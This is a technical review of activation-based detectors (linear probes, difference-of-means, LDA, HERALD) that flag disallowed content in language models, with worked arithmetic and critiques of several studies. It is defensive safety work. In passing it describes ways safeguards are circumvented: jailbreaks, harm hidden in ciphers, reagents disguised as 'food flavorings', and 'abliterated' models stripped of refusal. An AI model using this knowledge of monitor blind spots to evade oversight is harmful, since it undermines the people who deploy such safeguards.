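# Detecting disallowed content from a language model's internal activations

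## What does it mean to detect disallowed content from inside a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. Any organisation that offers one to the public has some text it does not want the program to accept or produce, such as instructions for a weapon or a promise the organisation cannot keep. Activation-based detection looks for such text using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the words, whereas most other methods use the words themselves. A detector reduces the activations to a single score and flags the text when the score is high enough. The most common detector of this kind is a *probe*, a small classifier that engineers train on the activations without changing the model.

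### From a prompt to its activations

Take the prompt "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there might be nine. It looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to every vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, a token's vector after layer $\ell$ is

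$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, while the feed-forward term depends only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The vector for "mix" therefore starts as a general representation of that word, and in later layers it can also carry information about "cleaners" and "never". After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

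An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the nine-token prompt produces 36,864 numbers at a single layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists six larger open models with between 40 and 88 layers.

Whoever builds a detector has to choose which layers and tokens to take activations from. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for cyber-attack requests, which use the activations of all tokens at one layer in the middle of the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses only the last token's activations at the last layer.

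A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation can reflect the whole request only at or after the request's last token. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares two such positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the fixed formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. The activation at the later position may already encode the reply the model is about to give, so a detector there could be picking up a coming refusal as well as harm in the request.

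### What counts as disallowed

Some rules concern safety. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the company's model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, the class in the Chemical Weapons Convention that includes nerve agents.

Other rules are specific to one company and have nothing to do with harm. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations labelled by whether the agent followed a written policy. One policy lets a customer-service agent give discounts of up to 15%. The agent must grant any request within that limit and refuse any request above it. In the sample conversation, a landscaping firm's agent quotes $10,005, the customer asks for $8,504, and the agent politely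 says that the price is final. The label is "fail", because the agent should have agreed. (Fifteen per cent off $10,005 is $8,504.25, so on a literal reading the customer asked for 25 cents too much and the agent was right to refuse.) The labelled violation is a polite refusal, in a conversation with no offensive or dangerous words.

The two examples also differ in whether the prompt or the response breaks the rule. A request for a nerve agent breaks the rule as soon as the user sends it, so a detector can flag the prompt before the model writes anything. The discount rule applies to the agent's answer, so a detector has to check the response, with the customer's request as context. A detector's scores on two test sets, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, measure different skills for the same reason. Khatri and colleagues note that BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers, tests whether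 responses are harmful, while AEGIS 2.0 tests the classification of prompts.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues look only at prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. But a prompt can look harmless and still lead to a harmful answer, and a harmful answer can look harmless when read without the prompt. In Anthropic's tests, for example, attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A detector has little chance of noticing this unless its input includes both sides of the conversation.

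### Keywords, guard models and activations

A keyword filter compares the text with a list of forbidden words. It takes very little compute, and anyone can see which words triggered it. But it would flag the question about household cleaners if the list paired "mix" with "cleaners", even though the user is asking how to stay safe, and it would miss the discount case. A *lexical baseline* is a trained version of this filter, a classifier that learns from labelled examples which words go with disallowed text. Researchers use it as the minimum that a more sophisticated detector should beat.

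A *guard model* is a second language model that classifies prompts or responses, usually against a list of hazard categories. Well-known examples are Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. A guard model can take account of context and phrasing, and Kramár and colleagues regard large language models as inherently more robust than probes on unfamiliar text. It needs nothing from the guarded model except the text, but it does require running an extra model. Khatri and colleagues point out that this also adds delay, because the prompt filter, the main model and the response filter must finish one after another before the user gets a reply.

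An activation detector avoids most of this computation because it reuses activations that the model must compute anyway to answer a prompt, and normally discards afterwards. A linear probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the products. The model itself performs about eight billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter, so the probe adds about one two-millionth to the computation for each token it scores. Khatri and colleagues use a larger probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million weights, which is still only 0.16% of the model's size. It ran in under a millisecond, while generating a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

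Cunningham and colleagues put the computation for a linear probe at about 0.1% of the guarded model's, compared with 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of various sizes. The 0.1% is illustrative, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the architecture. Based on the arithmetic above, the true figure is probably lower.

All this assumes access to the activations, which the company running the model has, as does anyone who downloads an open model. A law firm that rents a closed model over the internet gets only text back. But the firm can run an open model, a *surrogate*, over the same conversation and apply the detector to the surrogate's activations. Rachmil and colleagues do this for their main DynaBench results because the benchmark provides finished conversations but not access to the models that wrote them.

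The surrogate has to process the whole conversation from scratch, which removes most of the speed advantage. In the reported timings, the detector took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation when the activations already existed and 0.92 to 0.98 seconds with a surrogate. GPT-4o-mini took 1.47 seconds when prompted to judge the same conversations.

The surrogate loses time and may also lose information, though probably not much when the task is to judge whether a text breaks a rule, since the evidence is in the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It compares detectors trained on a model's original activations with detectors trained on the activations the same model produced when it reprocessed the conversation after it had been paraphrased, turned into one long message, or given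 an extra system prompt. The original activations always did best, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014 AUROC (a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Paraphrasing lowered AUROC by more, up to 0.10 on one model.

These results only partly apply to detecting disallowed content. The detectors had to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer, which concerns the model's behaviour rather than the content of a text. Also, the "surrogate" was never a different model.

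### Why detectors throw most of the numbers away

If each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only 80 labelled texts, some set of weights for a linear classifier will almost always separate the disallowed texts from the allowed ones, even if the labels are shuffled at random. A perfect fit to those texts is therefore no evidence that the classifier can detect disallowed content. Using fewer numbers makes an accidental fit less likely.

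The problem is worse for detectors that model how ordinary text spreads through activation space. With 4,096 numbers, there are about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate. Rachmil and colleagues generate 100 examples for each policy category and estimate the spread from the compliant ones among 80 of these. They keep only the 15 directions along which the compliant texts vary most, which reduces the number of variances and covariances to 120.

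They also compared their score with an older measure, the Mahalanobis distance. Both measure distance from typical compliant text, and they would be mathematically the same without the cut to 15 directions, so the comparison helps show whether the cut is useful. On activations from Qwen2.5-7B, their score reached an F1 of 82.2% and the Mahalanobis distance 67.2%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of violations caught and the share of flags that were correct.) On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 74.3% and 65.8%. With so few examples, most of what the cut removed was probably variation in topic, style or length that has no bearing on the rule.

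A short list of numbers is also easier to inspect. A person can sort a few hundred texts by one score and read the top twenty to form an opinion about what the score responds to, but 4,096 columns are too many to check this way.

The discarded part may contain the signal, because the directions of largest variation need not be the ones that separate allowed from disallowed text. Suppose that texts vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, which reflects their language, and 1 along another, on which disallowed texts lie 4 units higher than allowed ones. A reduction that keeps only the direction of largest variation preserves information about language but drops the direction that would have separated allowed from disallowed texts almost perfectly.

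A method that picks its directions from compliant text alone is especially likely to discard directions that could reveal a violation. A violation could stand out most on a direction where compliant texts hardly vary, but such directions are among the first to be discarded. Rachmil and colleagues tried keeping between 10 and 50 directions and found F1 between 72.4% and 76.7%, so the exact number matters little in that range, but this doesn't show what the remaining thousands contain. A probe needs labelled examples of both compliant and violating text, which it uses to choose a single direction that distinguishes them.

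### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever the method, the detector gives each text one number, the *score*. Here, a higher score means the text is more likely to be disallowed. The detector flags a text if its score is above the *threshold*. The ten texts and scores below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Text | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a nerve-agent synthesis | disallowed | 0.96 |
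| Request for working ransomware | disallowed | 0.88 |
| Question on protecting a server from ransomware | allowed | 0.79 |
| Request for a phishing email | disallowed | 0.74 |
| Scene from a crime novel with a poisoning | allowed | 0.61 |
| Request to track an ex-partner's phone | disallowed | 0.55 |
| Chemistry homework on reaction rates | allowed | 0.42 |
| Weapon request hidden in a cipher | disallowed | 0.31 |
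| Bread recipe | allowed | 0.12 |
| Translation of a menu | allowed | 0.05 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of disallowed texts that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of allowed texts that it flags. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches four of the five disallowed texts and wrongly flags two of the five allowed ones, so the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 40%. At 0.70, the rates are 60% and 20%. At 0.85, the detector flags no allowed texts but catches only two of the five disallowed ones. It catches all five, including the cipher, only if the threshold is lowered to 0.30, where it also flags three of the five allowed texts.

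Raising the threshold can lower both the TPR and the FPR and never raises either. A TPR is therefore hard to interpret without the FPR, because any detector can catch more disallowed content by flagging more. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compare how much harm it catches. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm. The gap between the two rates can't be used to choose a threshold in this table, because the TPR exceeds the FPR by 40 points at all four.

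The problem is that the scores of allowed and disallowed texts overlap. In particular, the question about protecting a server scores higher than the phishing request. That question is a *hard negative*, an allowed text that resembles a disallowed one. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber-attacks as their test case partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones.

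*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR) measures the overlap without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen disallowed text scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed text. The table has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. The disallowed text scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, such as one that flags 40% of a public service's ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason, so they measure the area on a logarithmic scale between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. Measuring rates that low takes a lot of data. A rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in a thousand allowed texts, and with only five allowed texts the measured false-positive rate can change only in steps of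 20 percentage points.

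## How is a direction for harmful content found and turned into a score?

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations of texts labelled disallowed, average those of texts labelled allowed, and take the direction from the allowed average to the disallowed one. The further a text's activation lies along this direction, the higher its score.

### The difference of means

Write $\mu_+$ for the mean activation of the violating texts and $\mu_-$ for the mean of the compliant ones. The direction $d$ and the score $s$ of an activation $x$ are

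$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot x$$

Dividing by the length of the difference makes $d$ a unit vector. This fixes the scale of the scores and leaves their order alone.

Here is an invented example in which an activation has three numbers instead of 4,096.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | (0, 1, 2) | 0.8 |
| Compliant | (2, 1, 2) | 2.0 |
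| Violating | (4, 4, 1) | 5.6 |
| Violating | (4, 6, 3) | 7.2 |
| New text | (3, 3, 9) | 4.2 |

The compliant mean is (1, 1, 2) and the violating mean is (4, 5, 2). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two means project to 1.4 and 6.4, and the midpoint between them, 3.9, can serve as a threshold. The new text scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 9 = 4.2, so the detector flags it.

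The third coordinate is 9, far outside the range of 1 to 3 in the labelled texts, but it has no effect on the score. Both classes average 2 on that coordinate, so the direction gives it a weight of zero. Using the midpoint as the threshold assigns a text to the class with the nearer mean. Here that is the violating class, whose mean is 7.3 away, while the other is 7.5 away. Both distances are larger than the 5 between the means, so the new text is unlike either group, but the score of 4.2 doesn't show this.

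### Unequal spread and correlated dimensions

The difference of means doesn't account for variation within each class. Suppose the first two coordinates again differ by 3 and 4 between the classes, but their standard deviations within each class are 1 and 4. Along the difference-of-means direction, (0.6, 0.8), the class means are 5 apart and the standard deviation is about 3.3, which gives an AUROC of 0.86 if the activations follow a normal distribution. A direction that relies almost entirely on the first coordinate reaches 0.99.

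Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, finds this better direction by dividing out the spread:

$$d \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. In the example, LDA turns (3, 4) into (3, 0.25). If all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means.

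Correlation can make a coordinate useful even if its average is the same in both classes. Suppose the first coordinate's average differs by 2 between the classes and the second's doesn't differ. Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. The difference of means ignores the second coordinate and gets an AUROC of 0.92. LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the variation due to length and raises the AUROC above 0.999.

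LDA requires estimating the 8.4 million variances and covariances in $\Sigma$, and a few hundred texts are too few to do this well. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which blends the estimated matrix with one that has equal variances and no correlations. Stronger shrinkage brings the LDA direction closer to the difference of means. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found that leaving out shrinkage lowered F1 by up to 27 points when they had little data. With shrinkage, LDA beat the difference of means by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

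### Logistic regression and a smoothed AUROC

Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, skips the covariance matrix and learns its weights $w$ and offset $b$ from the labels directly. It models the probability that a text is disallowed as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. In gradient descent, each step moves $w$ towards the disallowed activations and away from the allowed ones, and each text counts in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. If the weights start at zero, every text has a predicted probability of 0.5, so all errors are equally large. If there are also equal numbers of allowed and disallowed texts, the first step points exactly along the difference of means.

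The two directions diverge as training continues, because texts that the probe already classifies with confidence stop affecting $w$, and the texts near the boundary determine how it changes. A strong penalty keeps the weights small and the direction close to its starting point. A strong penalty is also sensible when there are few examples, because it limits fitting to chance patterns, so the two methods should produce much the same detector on small training sets.

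A third option is to optimise AUROC itself. AUROC only counts correctly ordered pairs, and a count gives an optimiser nothing to follow, because a tiny change in the direction usually leaves it unchanged. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, replaces the count with a smooth function of the gap between the two scores:

$$\hat{U}(d) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big(d \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

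The sum runs over every pair of a harmful text $i$ and a harmless text $j$, so there are 10,000 pairs for 100 texts of each kind. In the three-number example, the four gaps range from 3.6 to 6.4, so $\hat{U}$ is 0.99, while the true AUROC is 1. The optimiser starts from the difference of means and adjusts the direction for up to 300 steps, keeping its length at 1. Pairs with a wide gap in the right order have almost no influence, so the optimiser mainly corrects pairs that are close together or slightly out of order. The final direction can be far from the difference of means if a few unusual texts cause most of the overlap.

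### Two studies that fit such directions

Llorente-Saguer compared the difference of means with the smoothed AUROC on 12 small models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), each in three versions: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, whose weights have been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. For each model, he fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. He used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set contained 670 harmful prompts, including 300 from two collections not used for fitting, and 750 harmless ones, including 250 hard negatives from XSTest.

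Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier that checks only the final character can separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from all prompts before extracting activations. The test is still fairly easy, because every prompt is a single, undisguised request in English.

Optimising the smoothed AUROC gave a mean AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.975 for the difference of means. The paper's list of contributions attributes the 0.982 to the difference of means, but the per-model results contradict this. Both methods scored 0.988 on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2, while on the abliterated Qwen2.5 the difference of means scored 0.961 and the optimisation 0.981. The gain looks small in AUROC but is larger in the share of harmful prompts caught at a low false-positive rate.

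In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) apply the difference of means to written regulations instead of general harm. Their Internal Compliance Score projects the activation of a text's last token onto a direction computed from pairs of compliant and violating cases. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OmniCompliance, a dataset of cases from 20 domains such as the EU's data protection law, US health privacy law and Reddit's platform policy. Each case consists of a rule, a scenario and an outcome. They deleted the outcome from every text because it can reveal whether the case is a violation ("fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations").

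The paper subtracts the means in the opposite order, so a high score there means that the text complies. With that order, the new text in the three-number example would score −4.2, and the detector would flag it because it falls below the threshold of −3.9. This report reverses the sign so that a high score means a likely violation. The AUROC is the same either way, provided that violating texts are treated as the higher-scoring class after the reversal.

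The Internal Compliance Score reached a mean AUROC of 0.952 across the 20 domains. A logistic probe on the same activations matched or slightly beat it at every training size from 2 to 200 pairs. With ten pairs, the probe was ahead in 15 domains and by 0.003 on average. Correcting for unequal spread with LDA or whitening brought almost no significant improvement, and with two pairs LDA failed badly even with shrinkage. A small neural network on the same activations reached 0.966. For this task, the choice among linear methods hardly affects how well the scores rank texts, but the difference of means has the advantage of needing no optimiser or penalty tuning.

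### Choosing the layer and the token

A direction fitted at one layer may not work at the next, so both studies fit a separate direction at every layer. They then measure each direction's AUROC on labelled texts not used for fitting, keep the best layer, and report results on a third set of texts. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% of each domain's pairs to fit the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the final test. Choosing the layer on the test texts would make the reported AUROC too high, because some layer will always happen to suit those texts.

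How much the layer matters depends on the model. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards, and any layer near the chosen one would have done about as well. In Qwen2.5, AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, and Llorente-Saguer used the validation set to choose layer 22. In the same low-scoring layers, a detector that used the angle between the activation and a direction, ignoring the activation's length, stayed above 0.95. The most likely explanation is that activations in those layers vary so much in length that this obscures the signal in the projection. Sadhu and colleagues found no such problem at their chosen layers, where dividing each score by the activation's length changed AUROC by at most 0.001.

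Searching through layers also raises the score a direction can get by chance. Sadhu and colleagues replaced their fitted direction with a random one, let the same procedure pick the best of 17 positions (16 layers and the initial token vectors), and got an average AUROC of 0.71 on the test texts. Violating and compliant cases differ in so many ways that a random direction picks up some of the difference at most layers. Whether it scores violating cases higher or lower is a matter of chance, and the search picks a layer where it scores them higher. The 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.71 rather than 0.5. Random directions in Llorente-Saguer's study scored between 0.54 and 0.74, after he flipped the sign of any that came out below 0.5. Widening the search to more options raised the average for random directions to 0.77.

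The same search could include the token position, but both studies used one position throughout and then tried others. Llorente-Saguer's main method takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens, because base models have no chat format and so no fixed formatting tokens after the request. He also tried the last token on the four instruction-tuned models. The mean AUROC was 0.972 with the bare prompt and 0.993 with the prompt in the model's chat format, compared with 0.984 for the main method on the same models.

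The last token also worked best for the Internal Compliance Score, with an AUROC of 0.952. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. But a last-token detector depends on what the text ends with. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the scenario instead of before it, AUROC dropped to 0.668. In deployment, the text therefore has to have the same layout as the examples used to fit the detector. Conversations with thousands of tokens need other ways of combining scores, which a later section covers.

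### How many labelled examples a probe needs

Sadhu and colleagues say their score needs ten labelled pairs. Within a single domain, AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten, 0.947 with twenty and 0.952 with all the training pairs (up to 200). The choice of the ten pairs made little difference, as the standard deviation of AUROC over 50 random draws averaged 0.014.

The figure of ten covers only the training pairs. The layer and the threshold were each chosen using a separate labelled set of up to about 100 pairs, and these sets stayed at full size while the number of training pairs shrank. An organisation with only ten labelled pairs in total would have to guess the layer or reuse one from another domain. Reusing one would probably work, since using the same layer for all domains lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

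Ten pairs are also too few for a detector that must cover many kinds of content. In another experiment, Sadhu and colleagues fitted one direction to ten datasets on regulation, professional conduct and safety, then tested it on an eleventh. With ten pairs in total, the mean AUROC was 0.556, not much better than guessing. It rose to 0.615 with twenty pairs, 0.707 with ten pairs from each dataset (about 100 altogether), and 0.728 with all available pairs. For general harmful requests, Llorente-Saguer's difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the smoothed AUROC was still improving at 100.

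Often the shortage is on one side only. A company may have millions of ordinary conversations and three confirmed violations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether it is better to use all the ordinary examples or only as many as there are violations. A rough calculation for the difference of means suggests what to expect. If both classes have the same spread, the squared error of the estimated difference is proportional to

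$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

With three examples of each class, the sum is 0.67. With three violations and 1,750 ordinary texts, it is 0.33, the same as with six examples of each. An unlimited supply of ordinary text therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of examples in both classes. Once there are many violations, the remaining error is small either way.

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 legitimate emails available as negatives, and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest ones. Neither task involved harmful content. The probes included logistic regression and a comparison of the activation's angles to the two class means, but not the difference of means itself. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives improved AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty.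 With 50 to 150 positives, the improvement fell to 0.000 and 0.007, a pattern that fits the calculation.

These averages cover only the five best probes, so they may overstate the results. The benefit also didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 with few positive examples but the probes caught slightly less spam at a 1% false-positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also made the spam task easier by keeping only emails that the model classified correctly when asked.

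They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails modelled on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the real emails. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, particularly when there were very few real emails. The probes had apparently begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. Larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, with exceptions.

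Spam is common in a language model's training data, which probably makes it easy to find from a few examples. We can't safely assume that violations of an organisation's own discount policy are as easy to find. A handful of violations is also too few to estimate the true-positive rate precisely. For example, a detector that misses a third of violations would still catch all three in a sample of three about 30% of the time.

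### HERALD: a score from every layer

All the methods so far use a single layer. HERALD, which Mohammad and Bayazıt presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the last token's activation at every layer. It fits a separate LDA direction at each layer and computes the cosine of the angle between the activation and that direction, a number between −1 and 1, so a model with 32 layers produces a sequence of 32 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sequence for a harmful prompt typically starts near zero, begins to rise after about the eighth layer and ends above 0.4. For a harmless prompt, it stays flat or fluctuates around zero.

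HERALD then summarises the sequence in seven features. The values below are for two invented five-layer sequences with the same final projection. Here, the onset is the first layer at which the projection exceeds 0.25.

| Feature | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final projection | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean projection | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Rise from first to last layer | 0.4 | 0.3 |
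| Curvature (mean size of the change in slope) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of steps that go up | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Onset layer | 4 | 5 |
| Projection at onset | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A detector that used only the last layer would treat these two prompts alike. HERALD passes the seven features to a neural network with fewer than 300 weights, which can learn that a steady rise is more suspicious than a late jump. Most of the performance comes from the features, since logistic regression on the same seven numbers scores within one point of the network's F1. The features also differ by type of content. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, cross the onset threshold at about layer 7 and rise in 83% of steps. Prompts involving social stereotypes cross it at about layer 19 and rise in 58%.

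Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average F1 ranged from 84.7 to 89.3, 2.8 to 4.6 points above the better of two other activation methods on the same model. (These margins come from the results table; the abstract gives 2.3 to 4.1.) One of the two other methods applies a linear classifier to the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, and the second uses differences between activations at fixed layers. Neither is an ordinary probe at a layer chosen on held-out data, so the margins don't show that seven features beat one well-chosen projection. Mohammad and Bayazıt report, however, that the features improve on the final projection alone, most of all for jailbreaks.

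In the results table, HERALD beats all four guard models on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, only when OLMo2-7B supplies the activations. It scores 98.4 with that model, and the best guard scores 96.9. With the other three models, HERALD scores between 92.1 and 95.8, below two of the guards. The paper's text is therefore also wrong that HERALD beats all four guards whichever model supplies the activations.

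## Does harmful content occupy one region of activation space or several?

A fitting method returns a direction for any set of harmful and harmless prompts, even if the harmful ones have little in common. There are three accounts of what that direction represents. The simplest is that scams, weapon requests and hate speech all shift a model's activations the same way, so one direction covers them all. The second is that each kind of harm has its own direction, and these directions lie in a *subspace* with far fewer dimensions than the full 4,096-dimensional activation space. The third is that the direction depends mainly on which activations the detector uses, for example those from the last token or from all tokens combined.

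The answer affects how engineers should build a detector. If one direction covers all harm, training on labelled scams will help the detector catch weapon requests. If each kind of harm has its own direction, the detector needs examples of every kind. If the direction depends on which tokens are used to find it, engineers can't reuse it in a detector that uses different tokens.

### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

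In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, data theft and racial hate. They trained each probe to distinguish 10 harmful questions of one kind from 10 ordinary Alpaca instructions, using the attention term that a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds for each token. Each probe's weights define a direction, and the 55 sets of weights form a matrix with one row per kind of harm.

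To find out how many dimensions these rows need, they used a singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for most of the rows' total squared length. The squared singular value $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount that the $k$-th direction accounts for. The *effective rank* $K$ is the smallest number of directions that together reach a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

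$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \tau$$

Suppose there are only three probes, for scams, weapons and hate, and each has two weights.

| Scams, weapons, hate | $\sigma_1^2$ | $\sigma_2^2$ | Share of the first direction | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | 48 | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| (4, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | 48 | 18 | 73% | 2 |

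The weapons and hate probes differ in their second weight even where the effective rank is 1. An effective rank of 1 means the probes mostly agree, but their small differences could still distinguish one kind of harm from another.

With $\tau$ at 95%, the 55 real probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the rows are about equally long, this requires an average cosine of roughly 0.95 between them, or an angle of about 18 degrees. Qwen2-7B gave a similar result, but only at a lower $\tau$.

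Shah and colleagues conclude that a single dominant direction captures much of the structure in their 55 probes. But every probe used Alpaca as its harmless class, so anything that distinguishes the harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, such as their phrasing, will appear in all 55. Some results suggest that this happened. On 300 prompts from another collection, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When Shah and colleagues clustered the probe directions, the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. When they combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores, the resulting detector averaged only 65% accuracy on a mix of harmful requests and school maths problems.

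The test sets were also tiny. Each probe had 20 prompts, with 10% held out for testing. Either the test set contained tokens from just two prompts, or tokens from the same prompt were in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%, so the original directions didn't hold all the information about harm. But when Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four instruction-tuned models, removing the difference-of-means direction and refitting, AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.60 with his main method and to 0.78 with the last token. He takes this as evidence that each method concentrates the harm signal along one direction.

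However, the drop follows largely from the algebra. Removing the difference of means gives both classes the same mean in every direction, so no linear score can separate their averages, however many directions carried the signal before. Suppose harmless texts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (1, 1), with some independent noise. Either coordinate alone can detect harm, but removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) leaves nothing for a linear detector to find. Shah and colleagues instead removed the direction given by a probe's weights, which generally leaves part of the difference of means for the next probe. Their result is therefore more informative, despite its small test sets.

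### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models trained for chat usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may partly reflect the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed one average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful prompts that the model answered and for harmless prompts that it refused.

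These mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction. They grouped by whether the model refused at the last formatting token before the reply, although in Llama-2 this appeared only in the later layers. The difference of means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

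Zhao and colleagues then tested what each direction does by adding it to the activations of harmless prompts. Either direction can make a model refuse these prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Since the two can't be distinguished by refusals alone, the researchers reversed the meaning of the reply by appending a question that asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

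When a model is asked whether a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is harmful, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change the model's assessment of the request rather than simply push it towards agreement, because on ordinary prompts it produces refusals.

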